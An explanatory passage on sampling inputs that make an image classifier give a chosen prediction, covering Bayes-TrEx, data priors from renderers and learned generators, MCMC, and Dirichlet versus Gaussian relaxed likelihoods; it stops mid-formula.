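# Sampling inputs that make a neural network classifier give a chosen prediction

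## The problem: from a chosen prediction back to an input

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A small body of research works in the opposite direction. The user chooses the probabilities, for example "half corgi, half bread", and a method looks for pictures to which the classifier gives those probabilities. The pictures must also be plausible, meaning that they could have appeared among the data the classifier will be used on. This second requirement causes most of the difficulty. The idea also applies to other kinds of input, but the studies that introduced it used images.

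### Classifiers, predictions and level sets

Let $f$ be a classifier with $L$ classes and $x$ an input. The classifier's prediction for $x$ is $f(x)$, a vector of $L$ non-negative numbers that add up to one. Each entry is the classifier's confidence in one class. Confidence can differ from accuracy. For example, a classifier may give "cat" a confidence of 0.99 on each of a thousand pictures and be wrong on a hundred of them. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work finding that many modern networks are overconfident in this way.

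Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *BAYES-PROBE* using a classifier with two classes, corgi and bread. Its prediction should be close to (1, 0) for an ordinary photograph of a corgi and close to (0, 1) for one of a loaf. It gives (0.5, 0.5) to some pictures in between, and the set of all such pictures is a level set. In general, the level set for a target prediction $\mathbf{p}$ is the set of all inputs $x$ for which the classifier's prediction $f(x)$ equals $\mathbf{p}$. If each picture is a point on a map and the confidence in "corgi" is the height of the land there, the level set in this example is the contour line at height 0.5. Booth, Zhou and colleagues' conference poster *Bayes-TrEx*, which presents the same method under its later name, draws the level set as a slice through such a surface.

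A photograph altered by computer until the classifier predicts 0.5 for each class can lie on the same contour as a picture that could well occur in a collection of corgi and bread photographs and that the classifier also splits evenly. The prediction alone does not distinguish them, and counting dimensions suggests how much room a contour has for uninteresting pictures. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Fixing ten class probabilities that must add up to one imposes nine conditions on those 784 numbers, which typically leaves a surface of 775 dimensions. Digits that a person might actually write occupy a tiny part of that surface.

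### Two approaches that fall short

The simplest method is to search the test set, the labelled examples that developers hold back from training, for examples with the chosen prediction. This takes almost no effort, and the pictures are certainly real. But a good classifier gives most test pictures a confident and correct prediction, so borderline cases and confident mistakes are rare. For most pairs of MNIST digits, Booth and colleagues found no borderline test image. A test set also lacks pictures of things that nobody thought to collect.

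Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) had a related aim in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, which was to make pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit inside a network. They gave two further reasons for making such pictures instead of searching for them. The first is that the user may not know what data the network was trained on. The second is that a real photograph doesn't show which part of it activated the unit. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may or may not matter. Grass in a picture made from scratch to activate that unit is better evidence that it does.

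The other obvious approach is to make the picture. We start from some $x_0$, either a photograph or random noise, and measure how far its prediction is from the target with a distance $d(f(x), \mathbf{p})$, such as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities). We then work out which small change to each pixel would shrink the distance, make that change, and repeat. Most attacks on classifiers work roughly this way.

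The result depends on where the search starts. A search from noise tends to return something that still looks like noise, and one from a photograph tends to return nearly the same photograph, since changes too small for a person to notice can be enough to move the label from "lion" to "library". In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how confidently networks classify unrecognisable images. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps a mutant whenever the network's confidence in a class is higher than for the best image so far. On a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, fewer than 50 generations produced, for every digit, images that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like digits. They had guessed that a larger training set would make a network harder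 to fool, so they repeated the experiment on one trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. This network was somewhat harder to fool, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations of pixel-by-pixel mutation, although 45 classes still reached 99%. But when they switched to an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and people still could not recognise the images. Even after they retrained the digit classifier with the fooling images as an extra class, a new search still found new ones.

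Those networks are old, and the targets were all confident predictions such as "certainly a 3", never an even split between classes. But the cause is more general. Nothing in $d(f(x), \mathbf{p})$ favours a picture that looks like data, so the search need not end at one. The results do reveal something about the classifier, and they matter to anyone worried about attackers, but they are much less useful for predicting how the classifier will behave on the pictures it will actually receive.

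### The remedy, in words and as Bayes' rule

The way out is to build plausibility into the problem from the start. One first chooses a probability distribution over inputs, the data prior $p(x)$, which is high for inputs that resemble the data and tiny for noise. One then asks for random draws from this distribution, restricted to the level set. With the bold $\mathbf{p}$ for the target and the plain $p(\cdot)$ for a probability, this reads

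$$
p(x \mid f(x) = \mathbf{p}) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(f(x) = \mathbf{p} \mid x).
$$

This is Bayes' rule. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution to sample from. The second factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of the target given the input. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the formula leaves out the constant that makes the total probability equal one.

The roles in Bayes' rule may look odd here to readers who have used it elsewhere. *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (Speagle, 2019) describes the usual scientific setting, where the unknowns are a model's parameters and the evidence is a set of measurements. Here the classifier is fixed, the unknown is the picture, and the evidence is a prediction the user chooses.

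Because the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, the likelihood is one if $x$ produces the target and zero otherwise, and practical methods have to smooth it. The prior then ranks the inputs that remain. Suppose that only four pictures existed, and that the prior gave 0.6 to an ordinary corgi, 0.399 to an ordinary loaf, 0.000999 to a curled-up corgi, and 0.000001 to a doctored photograph. If the target is (0.5, 0.5) and the classifier gives that output only for the last two, the likelihood removes the first two. The last two have a total prior probability of 0.001, so after rescaling, the curled-up corgi has 99.9% of the posterior and the doctored photograph has 0.1%. A picture that is rare in the data can therefore still make up most of the samples, provided that the other pictures on the level set are rarer.

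Without the likelihood, the draws are just ordinary pictures from the data. The prior is needed to keep the fooling images from coming back. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about the prior for a closely related formula, which it describes as a "product of experts" in which one factor imposes the condition and the other keeps the search among realistic images.

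Speagle warns that the interpretation of any result is only as good as the models and priors behind it. For example, a picture to which the prior gives no probability will never appear among the samples, however interesting the classifier's response to it would be. The prior also weakens the argument about the lawn mower. If the prior comes from photographs, grass will tend to appear under a mower whether or not the classifier responds to grass.

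### Generators and random walks

In their poster, Booth and colleagues identify two obstacles to sampling from this posterior: the level set has little or no volume, and a picture has too many dimensions. The usual way around the second obstacle is to use a generator, a function $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an input. The search then runs over $z$. In the MNIST experiments of Booth and colleagues, $z$ had five entries, while each image had 784 pixels. A generator can be a hand-coded drawing program or a neural network trained on examples. Three kinds of learned generator matter for what follows.

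A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that vector. Training favours accurate rebuilding and also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard bell-curve distribution. The trained decoder can therefore turn random vectors drawn from that distribution into new pictures, though these tend to be somewhat blurred.

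A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts, a generator that makes pictures from random latent vectors and a discriminator that estimates whether a picture is real or generated. The generator is trained to make the discriminator wrong as often as possible. Its pictures are typically sharper than a VAE's, but they may cover only part of the variety in the data.

Diffusion models work more gradually. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that turns data into noise little by little and a network that learns to reverse it. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. This is slow, but it lets the user steer the picture toward a desired result at each step.

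One could in principle draw latent vectors at random, generate a picture from each, and keep those with the right prediction, but if one picture in 100,000 qualifies, each sample takes 100,000 attempts on average. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is more efficient. In its simplest form, it is a random walk that proposes a point near the current one, then moves there or stays put depending on how probable the two points are. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the constant missing from Bayes' rule cancels out.

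### Where the idea came from

Learned generators have been used in this kind of search since at least 2016. In May of that year, Nguyen and colleagues published a method for activation maximisation, the task of finding a picture that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. They searched over the latent codes of an image generator instead of individual pixels. In December, the *Plug & Play* paper added a prior on the latent codes and recast the whole family of methods as sampling from $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is a class.

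That second factor differs from the one in the formula above because it is the classifier's own probability for the class $y$. If the classifier's confidence in "corgi" is 0.5 for one picture and 1 for another equally plausible picture, the first gets half the weight of the second. As written, the formula favours high confidence and gives the user no way to request a confidence of exactly 0.5.

In January 2020, Serena Booth, Ankit Shah, Yilun Zhou and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced a way to sample inputs that give a chosen prediction, in their study of prediction-matching examples. They defined the prediction level set, wrote down the posterior for an arbitrary target, and sampled from it for simple drawings of houses and rockets and for MNIST digits. Their sampler needs only the classifier's output, not its gradients, so it also works with classifiers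 that are not neural networks. In February 2020 they released a successor, Bayes-Probe, and added experiments on small pictures of clothing and computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. They later renamed it Bayes-TrEx, for "transparency by example", and presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2021.

### What the samples are for

The aim was to understand a trained classifier better than its accuracy figure allows. Samples predicted with near-certainty show what the classifier treats as a typical member of a class. Samples given equal probability of belonging to two classes show where it draws the line between them, and often which feature decides the prediction. If the user removes a class from the data prior and then asks for high confidence in that class, every successful sample is a confident mistake. In the MIT news article *More transparency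 and understanding into machine behaviors* (Gordon, 2021), Zhou says such mistakes are especially alarming because users trust a high reported confidence and may not notice the error for a long time. The article gives the examples of a doctor looking for misread X-rays and a developer checking how a self-driving car would classify a Segway. These are hopes for the method; the published Bayes-TrEx experiments used only digits, clothes and rendered blocks.

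The samples can also be used with other explanation methods, many of which explain one prediction at a time and so require an input worth explaining. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction. Booth and colleagues sampled a scene of three cylinders and two spheres that the classifier was 93.5% confident contained one cube. The saliency map highlighted a shiny red cylinder at the front, and when they removed that cylinder, the confidence fell to 29.0%. The removal test is more convincing evidence than the map that the cylinder affected the prediction, since earlier work had found that saliency methods can produce reasonable-looking maps even for networks with random weights.

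## Choosing the data prior

Every sample comes from the data prior, so the user has to choose the prior first. This means choosing a type of generator and the images it should produce. The images need not resemble the classifier's training data.

### Writing the generator by hand

Booth and colleagues wrote a short program to draw their houses and rockets. It picks a house or a rocket with equal probability, samples the width and height of a rectangle and the height of the triangle on top from normal distributions, and renders the result. The average width is 10 for a rocket and 30 for a house. These three numbers form the latent vector, and the program specifies their distribution exactly.

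The same group later did this on a larger scale with CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. Here the latent vector describes a scene, including the position and colour of each object. One can easily edit the generator, for example by deleting "cube" from the list of shapes to get scenes without cubes. The scene description also gives the right answer for every picture, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the classifier made a mistake.

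The CLEVR renderer is not differentiable, so the sampler cannot calculate which small change to the scene would bring the prediction closer to the target and has to try changes at random. Rendering is also slow. Booth and colleagues measured 3.75 seconds per sampling step on one graphics card and stopped after 500 samples, or about half an hour. And somebody has to describe the subject in code, which is easy for coloured blocks but much harder for X-rays or street photographs.

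### Learning the generator from data

Nobody has a formula for how people write digits, so for MNIST the generator has to learn from examples. Besides a VAE, GAN or diffusion model, it can be a normalising flow, which is a network that turns noise into a picture through exactly reversible steps, so its latent vector must have as many entries as the picture has pixel values.

Random walks become harder as the latent vector gets larger, and Booth and colleagues describe their method as limited to small latent spaces. In *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), the GAN for 32 × 32 colour pictures has 128 latent entries and the flow has 3,072. A basic diffusion model adds fresh noise at every step, so with 50 steps it would use 156,672 random numbers for a picture of the same size. Some versions avoid this by drawing only the starting noise at random.

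In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model as sources of test pictures for classifiers. They started from generated pictures that the classifier labelled correctly and mutated the latent vectors until the label changed. Two people then judged whether each picture still fit the dataset's subject, for example whether it was a handwritten digit at all. With the larger of two mutation sizes, both judges accepted 74% of the VAE's MNIST pictures, 70% of the GAN's and 40% of the diffusion model's. On CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the diffusion model did best at 62%, compared with 32% for the GAN and 31% for the VAE. The VAE barely worked on ImageNet, where only 14 of its 100 attempts at a teddy bear were recognised by the classifier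 before any mutation.

These percentages would probably differ under posterior sampling. The search by Maryam and colleagues kept each latent entry within the range seen in training but did not otherwise favour probable latent vectors, so it could return improbable ones. The ranking is still useful because it shows that a simple generator is good enough for digits but photographs need a stronger one.

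The table compares the options. Maryam and colleagues reported the training and running times for VAEs, GANs and diffusion models on MNIST, and Venkatraman and colleagues reported the time for the flow on CIFAR-10.

| Generator | Realism | Coverage of the data | Latent entries | Gradients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | As good as the program | Only what its author described | A few per object | None for CLEVR | No training; 3.75 s per sampling step |
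| VAE | Blurred | Usually broad on simple data | 5 to 1,024 | Yes | 6 min to train; 0.27 ms per picture |
| GAN | Sharp | May miss whole groups of pictures | 5 to 512 | Yes | 9 min to train; 0.7 ms per picture |
| Flow | Sharp | Usually broad | One per pixel value | Yes, but slow | Nearly an hour per 1,000 samples |
| Diffusion | Best on complex photographs | Broad, but thin on rare pictures | 16,384 in a compressed model | Yes, but slow | 405 min to adapt; 0.96 s per picture |

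Running time matters more here than in ordinary image generation, because a random walk needs a new picture at every step. At the speeds in the table, generating the pictures for 2,000 steps takes about half a second with the VAE and 32 minutes with the diffusion model, not counting the time to compute gradients. Training time can favor the diffusion model, however. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues list 15 days to train the GAN, but only 30 minutes to adapt a ready-made diffusion model.

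### Why it is enough to sample latent vectors

The posterior is a distribution over pictures, but the random walk moves through latent vectors. Booth and colleagues sampled latent vectors in place of pictures without proving that this is valid. Venkatraman and colleagues give a short proof (Proposition 3.1) that covers any generator that turns random numbers into pictures by a fixed rule.

Let $r(x)$ be the likelihood, a score that is high when the prediction $f(x)$ is near the target. We want to sample pictures $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,r(x)$. As we show next, we can do this by drawing $z$ with probability proportional to $p(z)\,r(g(z))$ and computing $x = g(z)$.

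1. Take any set $E$ of pictures, such as all pictures of a 7 with a crossbar. Let $D$ be the set of all latent vectors that $g$ turns into a picture in $E$.
2. The generator produces a picture in $E$ exactly when the latent vector falls in $D$. The prior probability of $E$ is therefore the prior probability of $D$.
3. Now weight each latent vector by the score of its picture. The new probability of $D$ is

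$$
\frac{1}{C}\int_D p(z)\,r(g(z))\,dz, \qquad C=\int p(z)\,r(g(z))\,dz .
$$

4. The weight depends on $z$ only through the picture $g(z)$. Adding up the weights over $D$ thus gives the same total as weighting the pictures in $E$ directly, and the constant $C$ is the same too. Since this holds for every set $E$, the two procedures give the same distribution over pictures.

For example, suppose there are four equally likely latent vectors. Three produce picture A, which has a score of 0.2, and one produces picture B, which has a score of 1. Each vector for A has weight 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so their total weight is 0.15, and the vector for B has weight 0.25. After rescaling, A has probability 37.5% and B has 62.5%. Working with the pictures directly gives the same answer, because A has prior probability 0.75 and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.

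The example also shows why $g$ need not be invertible. Three latent vectors map to the same picture and their weights add up, so we never have to recover $z$ from $x$.

The random walk needs only $p(z)$, which is a standard normal density, and $r(g(z))$, which we compute by running the generator and then the classifier. It does not need the density $p(x)$, which would be difficult to compute for a flow and usually impossible for a GAN. For example, a GAN with five latent entries and 784 pixels produces pictures that lie on a five-dimensional surface in the space of all pictures, so their distribution has no ordinary density in that space.

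There is one condition: the constant $C$ must be finite and greater than zero. Without smoothing, $r$ would typically make $C$ zero.

A latent vector near the centre of the bell curve does not necessarily produce an especially common picture. In the example, all four vectors are equally probable, but A is three times as probable as B under the prior. The proposition guarantees the right distribution relative to the generator, but not that the generator resembles the real data.

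### The learned priors in Bayes-TrEx

Booth and colleagues trained VAEs and GANs, all with five latent entries, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. To compare their quality, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one runs real and generated pictures through a fixed image-recognition network called Inception and records a list of internal activations for each picture. One then calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these lists, separately for the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$). The distance is

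$$
\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),
$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is zero when the means and covariances agree, so lower is better.

On MNIST, the GAN had an FID of 11.83 and the VAE 72.33. On Fashion-MNIST, the GAN had 29.44 and the VAE 87.89. Booth and colleagues concluded that the GANs were more representative of the data. They used only 1,000 samples for each score, and FID tends to be too high on small sets, so these scores are not comparable with published scores from larger sets. But the gap is large, and it persisted when they retrained the generators with one digit missing. Those GANs scored between 11.64 and 13.57, and the VAEs between 62.45 and 75.36.

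The meaning of the gap is less clear. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that FID mixes the quality of individual pictures with the variety of the whole set. A GAN could produce sharper pictures than a VAE while leaving out some styles of handwriting altogether.

A VAE's samples are blurry because, when a latent vector could stand for several different sharp pictures, training favors the output with the smallest expected error, which is something like their average. Blurred digits are therefore plausible under a VAE prior even though people don't write them. If the target is an even split between classes, the sampler can reach it by overlapping faint digits, and we learn little from such a sample about how the classifier treats handwriting.

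A GAN produces sharp images, but it may have mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in the data, even though each sample looks convincing. It can also produce sharp marks that look handwritten but are not digits.

Booth and colleagues used GANs for confident predictions and VAEs for predictions split between two classes, because the GANs rarely produced ambiguous images. This is a reasonable compromise, but differences between their ambiguous and confident samples may come partly from the generators.

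Better generators seem to help. Venkatraman and colleagues used the same gradient-based random walk to sample CIFAR-10 pictures of a given class from a GAN and from a flow. The flow's samples were closer to real pictures of that class, with an average FID of 46.69 compared with 75.33 for the GAN's. Their likelihood was the classifier's probability for the class, so the experiment did not test targets such as an even split between classes.

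### Fitting the prior to the question

The prior can imitate the training data, but it doesn't have to. Booth and colleagues distinguish four relations between the prior and the classifier's training distribution, based on which inputs each can produce.

| Prior compared with the training distribution | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A generator trained on the same ten digits as the classifier | What does the classifier treat as typical of a class, and where are its boundaries? |
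| Narrower | CLEVR scenes without cubes | Which familiar objects does the classifier confidently mistake for a cube? |
| Overlapping | CLEVR scenes without cubes but with cones, a shape absent from training | How does the classifier treat a new object among familiar ones? |
| Disjoint | Digits 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8, for a classifier trained only on 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 | Which unfamiliar pictures does the classifier confidently place in a class it knows? |

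A disjoint prior can also contain the same classes in a different style. Booth and colleagues sampled from a prior of handwritten digits to see whether the confidence of a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers was still justified.

Changing the relation takes little work with a renderer, but usually requires retraining a learned generator. For MNIST alone, Booth and colleagues trained twelve GANs: one on all the digits, ten with a single digit left out, and one on the five digits in the last row of the table. A learned generator also gives a weaker guarantee that a class is excluded. A scene program without cubes cannot produce a cube, but a GAN trained without 8s might still produce one by blending a 3 with a 6. The classifier would then be right to call it an 8, so someone has to look at the samples before counting them as mistakes.

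### What the generator leaves out

The samples show how the classifier behaves only on pictures the generator can make. If the generator never draws 7s with a crossbar, the sampler will never reveal that the classifier misclassifies them, however long it runs. The user gets no warning, since the other samples may all look fine. Booth and colleagues compare this to software testing, where finding no faults does not prove there are none, and they worry that clean results could lead people to trust a classifier too much.

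How serious this is depends on how much of the data current generators cover. The usual measure is recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generator's output. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall on ImageNet of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, an older GAN, and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, a later one. DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2, which build a picture over many steps, reach 0.57 and 0.59, and the paper's own one-step models range from 0.56 to 0.62. Coverage has clearly improved since BigGAN-deep, but recent models differ little.

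Recall estimates are unreliable, so they don't show that the best of these models misses 38% of ImageNet. Recall is estimated by drawing a sphere around each generated picture in a space of image features, reaching as far as its nearest generated neighbours, and counting the real pictures inside. Naeem and colleagues found that such measures can give two identical distributions less than a perfect score, which makes coverage look too low. Recall can also make coverage look too high. *M3-Score* (2026) notes, in a study of generated medical images, that the spheres grow when generated pictures lie further apart, so recall can rise while variety falls. *Position* (2025) reports that all the measures of quality and variety it examined failed many simple sanity checks.

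*CADMA* (2026) proposes a stricter way to count coverage. It draws the spheres around real pictures and lets each generated picture account for at most one of them, so a few generated pictures cannot make a whole region look covered. In controlled tests where the true coverage was known, its estimate was off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.213 for ordinary recall. The method still depends on the network that supplies the image features, and most of these tests created gaps by deliberately removing or replacing pictures, so the gaps may not resemble those of a real generator.

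*CADMA*'s most useful result for choosing a prior is a list of specific ways that generated pictures differ from real ones. Among 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures generated by StyleGAN-XL, it found too many red cars, few ostrich-like birds, and no counterparts for some real pictures of roosters and old-style aircraft. If a classifier confidently labelled roosters as frogs, sampling with StyleGAN-XL as the prior would probably never reveal the error.

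Rare pictures matter here because borderline cases and confident mistakes are often rare. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that GANs and diffusion models tend to under-represent the sparse regions of the data. Many random walks are practical only with a generator that needs few steps, but according to *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026), cutting a diffusion model's steps reduces the kinds of picture it covers. The same paper works on a training method that guarantees a generated picture near every training image, though earlier versions of that method produced poorer pictures.

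A generator could cover the training set well just by copying it, so *M3-Score* also counts how many generated pictures lie closer to a real one than real pictures typically lie to each other. A prior made of near-copies would add little beyond what a search through the existing data would find.

If a coverage measure finds real pictures that the generator misses, the user can run the classifier on them directly. This would catch the misread roosters, as long as the data set contains roosters.

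## Writing the target as a likelihood

Bayes' rule combines the data prior the user has chosen with a likelihood. Random walks cannot work with an all-or-nothing likelihood, so both MIT studies used a relaxed likelihood, a smooth score that is high when the prediction is near the target. The choice of score determines how close the samples come to the target and, less obviously, affects which inputs on the level set appear most often.

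A small example makes both effects easy to calculate. Let the input be a single number $x$. Inputs of class A follow a bell curve with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, written N(−2, 1), and inputs of class B follow N(2, 1). The two classes are equally common, so the prior $p(x)$ is the average of the two curves. The best possible classifier then gives class B a confidence of

$$
f(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-4x)} .
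$$

The confidence is 0.5 at $x = 0$, 0.88 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.9997 at $x = 2$. Only about 1.1% of draws from the prior have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, because $x$ must be within about 0.1 of zero.

### Why an exact match is out of reach

If the target is 0.5, the level set in this example is the single point $x = 0$, and a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting it. The same problem occurs in higher dimensions. A drawing of a house or rocket has three latent entries, and fixing the classifier's confidence leaves a two-dimensional surface, which has no volume. Some classifiers, such as decision trees, avoid this problem because they give the same prediction across a whole region of inputs, but the output of a neural network usually varies continuously.

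Booth and colleagues explain why two standard kinds of MCMC fail here. A random-walk sampler compares the posterior at the current and proposed points, but both values are zero unless the walk happens to land on the level set. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the posterior to choose its moves, but the posterior is flat off the level set, where it is zero whether the prediction is 0.499 or 0.001.

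Sometimes no exact match exists. The MNIST generators had five latent entries, while a target for ten digits sets nine independent conditions, and five unknowns cannot usually satisfy nine equations. An even split between 1 and 7 is easier to match because the classifier gives the other eight digits almost no probability over large regions. In practice, the only remaining condition is that 1 and 7 must be equally likely. A target of 0.1 for every digit imposes all nine conditions, so usually only a near match is possible.

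The remedy is familiar from approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods for fitting simulators whose output never reproduces the measured data exactly. These methods accept near misses and give closer ones more weight. *Asymptotically exact inference in differentiable generative models* (Graham and Storkey, 2016) notes that the weighting can be interpreted as measurement noise, but that researchers seem to choose it more often for computational efficiency. The efficiency explanation fits classifiers better, since a trained classifier's output normally contains no noise. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), which used the same relaxation to study robot controllers, acknowledges using the terms prior, likelihood and posterior "quite liberally".

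### The Dirichlet relaxation

In their January 2020 study, Booth and colleagues treated the target as a noisy version of the prediction. The noise came from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to one and has one positive parameter per class. They set these parameters to $\alpha f(x)$, where $\alpha$ is a number the user chooses:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf p}_x \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha f(x)), \qquad
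p(\tilde{\mathbf p}_x = \mathbf p \mid x) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha)}{\prod_l \Gamma(\alpha f_l)} \prod_l p_l^{\,\alpha f_l - 1}.
$$

Here $f_l$ is the classifier's confidence in class $l$, $p_l$ is the target for that class, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The density on the right is the relaxed likelihood. The noisy list $\tilde{\mathbf p}_x$ has mean $f(x)$ for any $\alpha$, and its entry for class $l$ has variance $f_l(1-f_l)/(\alpha+1)$. Predictions can therefore fall far from the target when $\alpha$ is low, and raising $\alpha$ forces them closer. Booth and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ for the houses and rockets.

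With two classes, a target of 0.5 and $\alpha = 10$, the ratio of the likelihood at a prediction of $f$ to the likelihood at a perfect match simplifies to $\Gamma(5)^2 / (\Gamma(10f)\,\Gamma(10-10f))$. For $f = 0.7$ this is 576/1440, or 0.4, so a prediction of 0.7 is only mildly worse than one of 0.5.

The Dirichlet score fails when the target contains an exact zero. If $p_l = 0$, the factor $p_l^{\,\alpha f_l - 1}$ is infinite when $\alpha f_l$ is below one and zero when it is above one. At $\alpha = 10$, every input with a confidence below 0.1 in that class would get an infinite score, and the sampler could not rank them. Booth and colleagues instead used small positive values. For an even split between 1 and 7, their target was 0.46 for each of those digits and 0.01 for each of the other eight. Their targets for confident houses and rockets were 0.999 and 0.001.

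Small positive targets cause a subtler problem. With two classes, $\alpha = 10$ and a target of 0.999, the score peaks at a prediction of about 0.977 rather than 0.999, and an exact match scores only about a ninth as much as the peak. This may partly explain why the inputs sampled to be confidently classified as houses and rockets in the study had an average confidence of 94.9%.

The effect is more extreme with ten classes. Suppose the classifier gives almost exactly 0.5 each to 1 and 7, and one in a million to every other digit. A user would probably consider this an ideal even split. But at $\alpha = 10$ this prediction scores less than $10^{-30}$ times as much as an exact match with the 0.46 target, because the score falls roughly in proportion to each of the eight small probabilities. The Dirichlet relaxation therefore requires the other eight digits to keep a little probability, which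 may favour smudged pictures over clean ones.

### The Gaussian relaxation

Bayes-TrEx uses ordinary bell-curve noise instead. Booth and colleagues add independent noise of width $\sigma$ to each class probability and evaluate the density at the target:

$$
u_i \mid x \sim \mathcal N(f(x)_i, \sigma^2), \qquad
p(\mathbf u = \mathbf p \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i (f(x)_i - p_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).
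$$

The noisy values $u_i$ can be negative and need not add up to one, but this is harmless because the method evaluates the density only at the target. Exact zeros are allowed, the score always peaks at an exact match, and confidences of 0.001 and 0.000001 in an uninvolved class get almost the same score. For the 0.46 target with $\sigma = 0.05$, the clean even split above scores 0.45 times the maximum.

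Booth and colleagues chose $\sigma = 0.05$ in all their Bayes-TrEx experiments. The table compares this setting with the earlier Dirichlet score for two classes and a target of 0.5. Each entry gives the score as a share of the maximum.

| Prediction | Dirichlet, α = 10 | Gaussian, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.00000000000001 |

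The Gaussian column uses the confidence in only one class. Including both classes would count the same error twice and give a prediction of 0.7 a score of about 0.0000001. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the settings, since a Dirichlet with $\alpha = 99$ also has a standard deviation of 0.05 around an even split.

In the two-class example with a target of 0.5, the slope of $f$ at $x = 0$ is exactly 1, so near that point $f(x) \approx 0.5 + x$ and the Gaussian score is close to $\exp(-x^2/(2 \times 0.05^2))$. The prior is nearly constant where this score is large, so the posterior is close to N(0, 0.05²). About 95% of posterior draws have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 1.1% of prior draws. With the Dirichlet score at $\alpha = 10$, the share is about 45%.

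### How much tolerance to allow

A larger $\sigma$ makes sampling easier but moves the samples closer to the prior. When inputs that meet the target are rare, even a modest increase can make most samples miss it. Suppose we raise $\sigma$ to 0.2 in the example and keep the target at 0.5. An input that the classifier is certain about now has a likelihood of about 0.04 times the maximum. But such inputs are so much more common than ambiguous ones that about 57% of the draws would be inputs to which the classifier gives one class more than 90% confidence.

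A very small $\sigma$, by contrast, makes the posterior a thin layer around the level set. Magnani (2022) explains in *Monte Carlo with Soft Constraints* that standard samplers then have to take steps about as short as the layer is thick. Booth and colleagues suggest that one could also start with a large $\sigma$ and reduce it gradually.

In *RoCUS*, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fixed width with a rule: the user chooses a share $\alpha$ of the prior (unrelated to the Dirichlet $\alpha$), and the method sets $\sigma$ so that this share of prior draws falls within $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ of the target. The factor $\sqrt{3}$ comes from replacing the bell curve with a flat distribution of the same standard deviation, which extends $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$ to either side. One advantage is that the result does not depend on units, such as whether a robot's path is measured in metres or centimetres.

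In the two-class example, $\sigma = 0.05$ corresponds to a share of just under 1%. A share of 10% would give $\sigma \approx 0.26$ and predictions ranging from 0.05 to 0.95. The share therefore has to be smaller for rarer targets. For a very rare target, one also needs many prior draws to estimate it at all.

No positive $\sigma$ guarantees that a particular sample matches the target. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) makes this point about soft conditions on generated data in general, and adds that simple rejection or reweighting becomes ineffective when the condition is rare. Here, checking each sample's prediction and discarding those that miss the target takes little computation, because the relaxed likelihood has already brought most samples near it.

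### Shorter targets for many classes

The full Gaussian score compares one number per class, and Booth and colleagues warn that this scales poorly with many classes. The Dirichlet score scales even worse. On ImageNet, an even split between two classes leaves 998 others, and a target of 0.01 for each would add up to 9.98, more than the allowed total of 1. The user would have to choose a much smaller value, and 998 nearly irrelevant probabilities would then influence the score. For common questions, Bayes-TrEx reduces the target to one or two numbers.

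To find inputs that the classifier confidently places in class $i$, it is enough to look at that class:

$$
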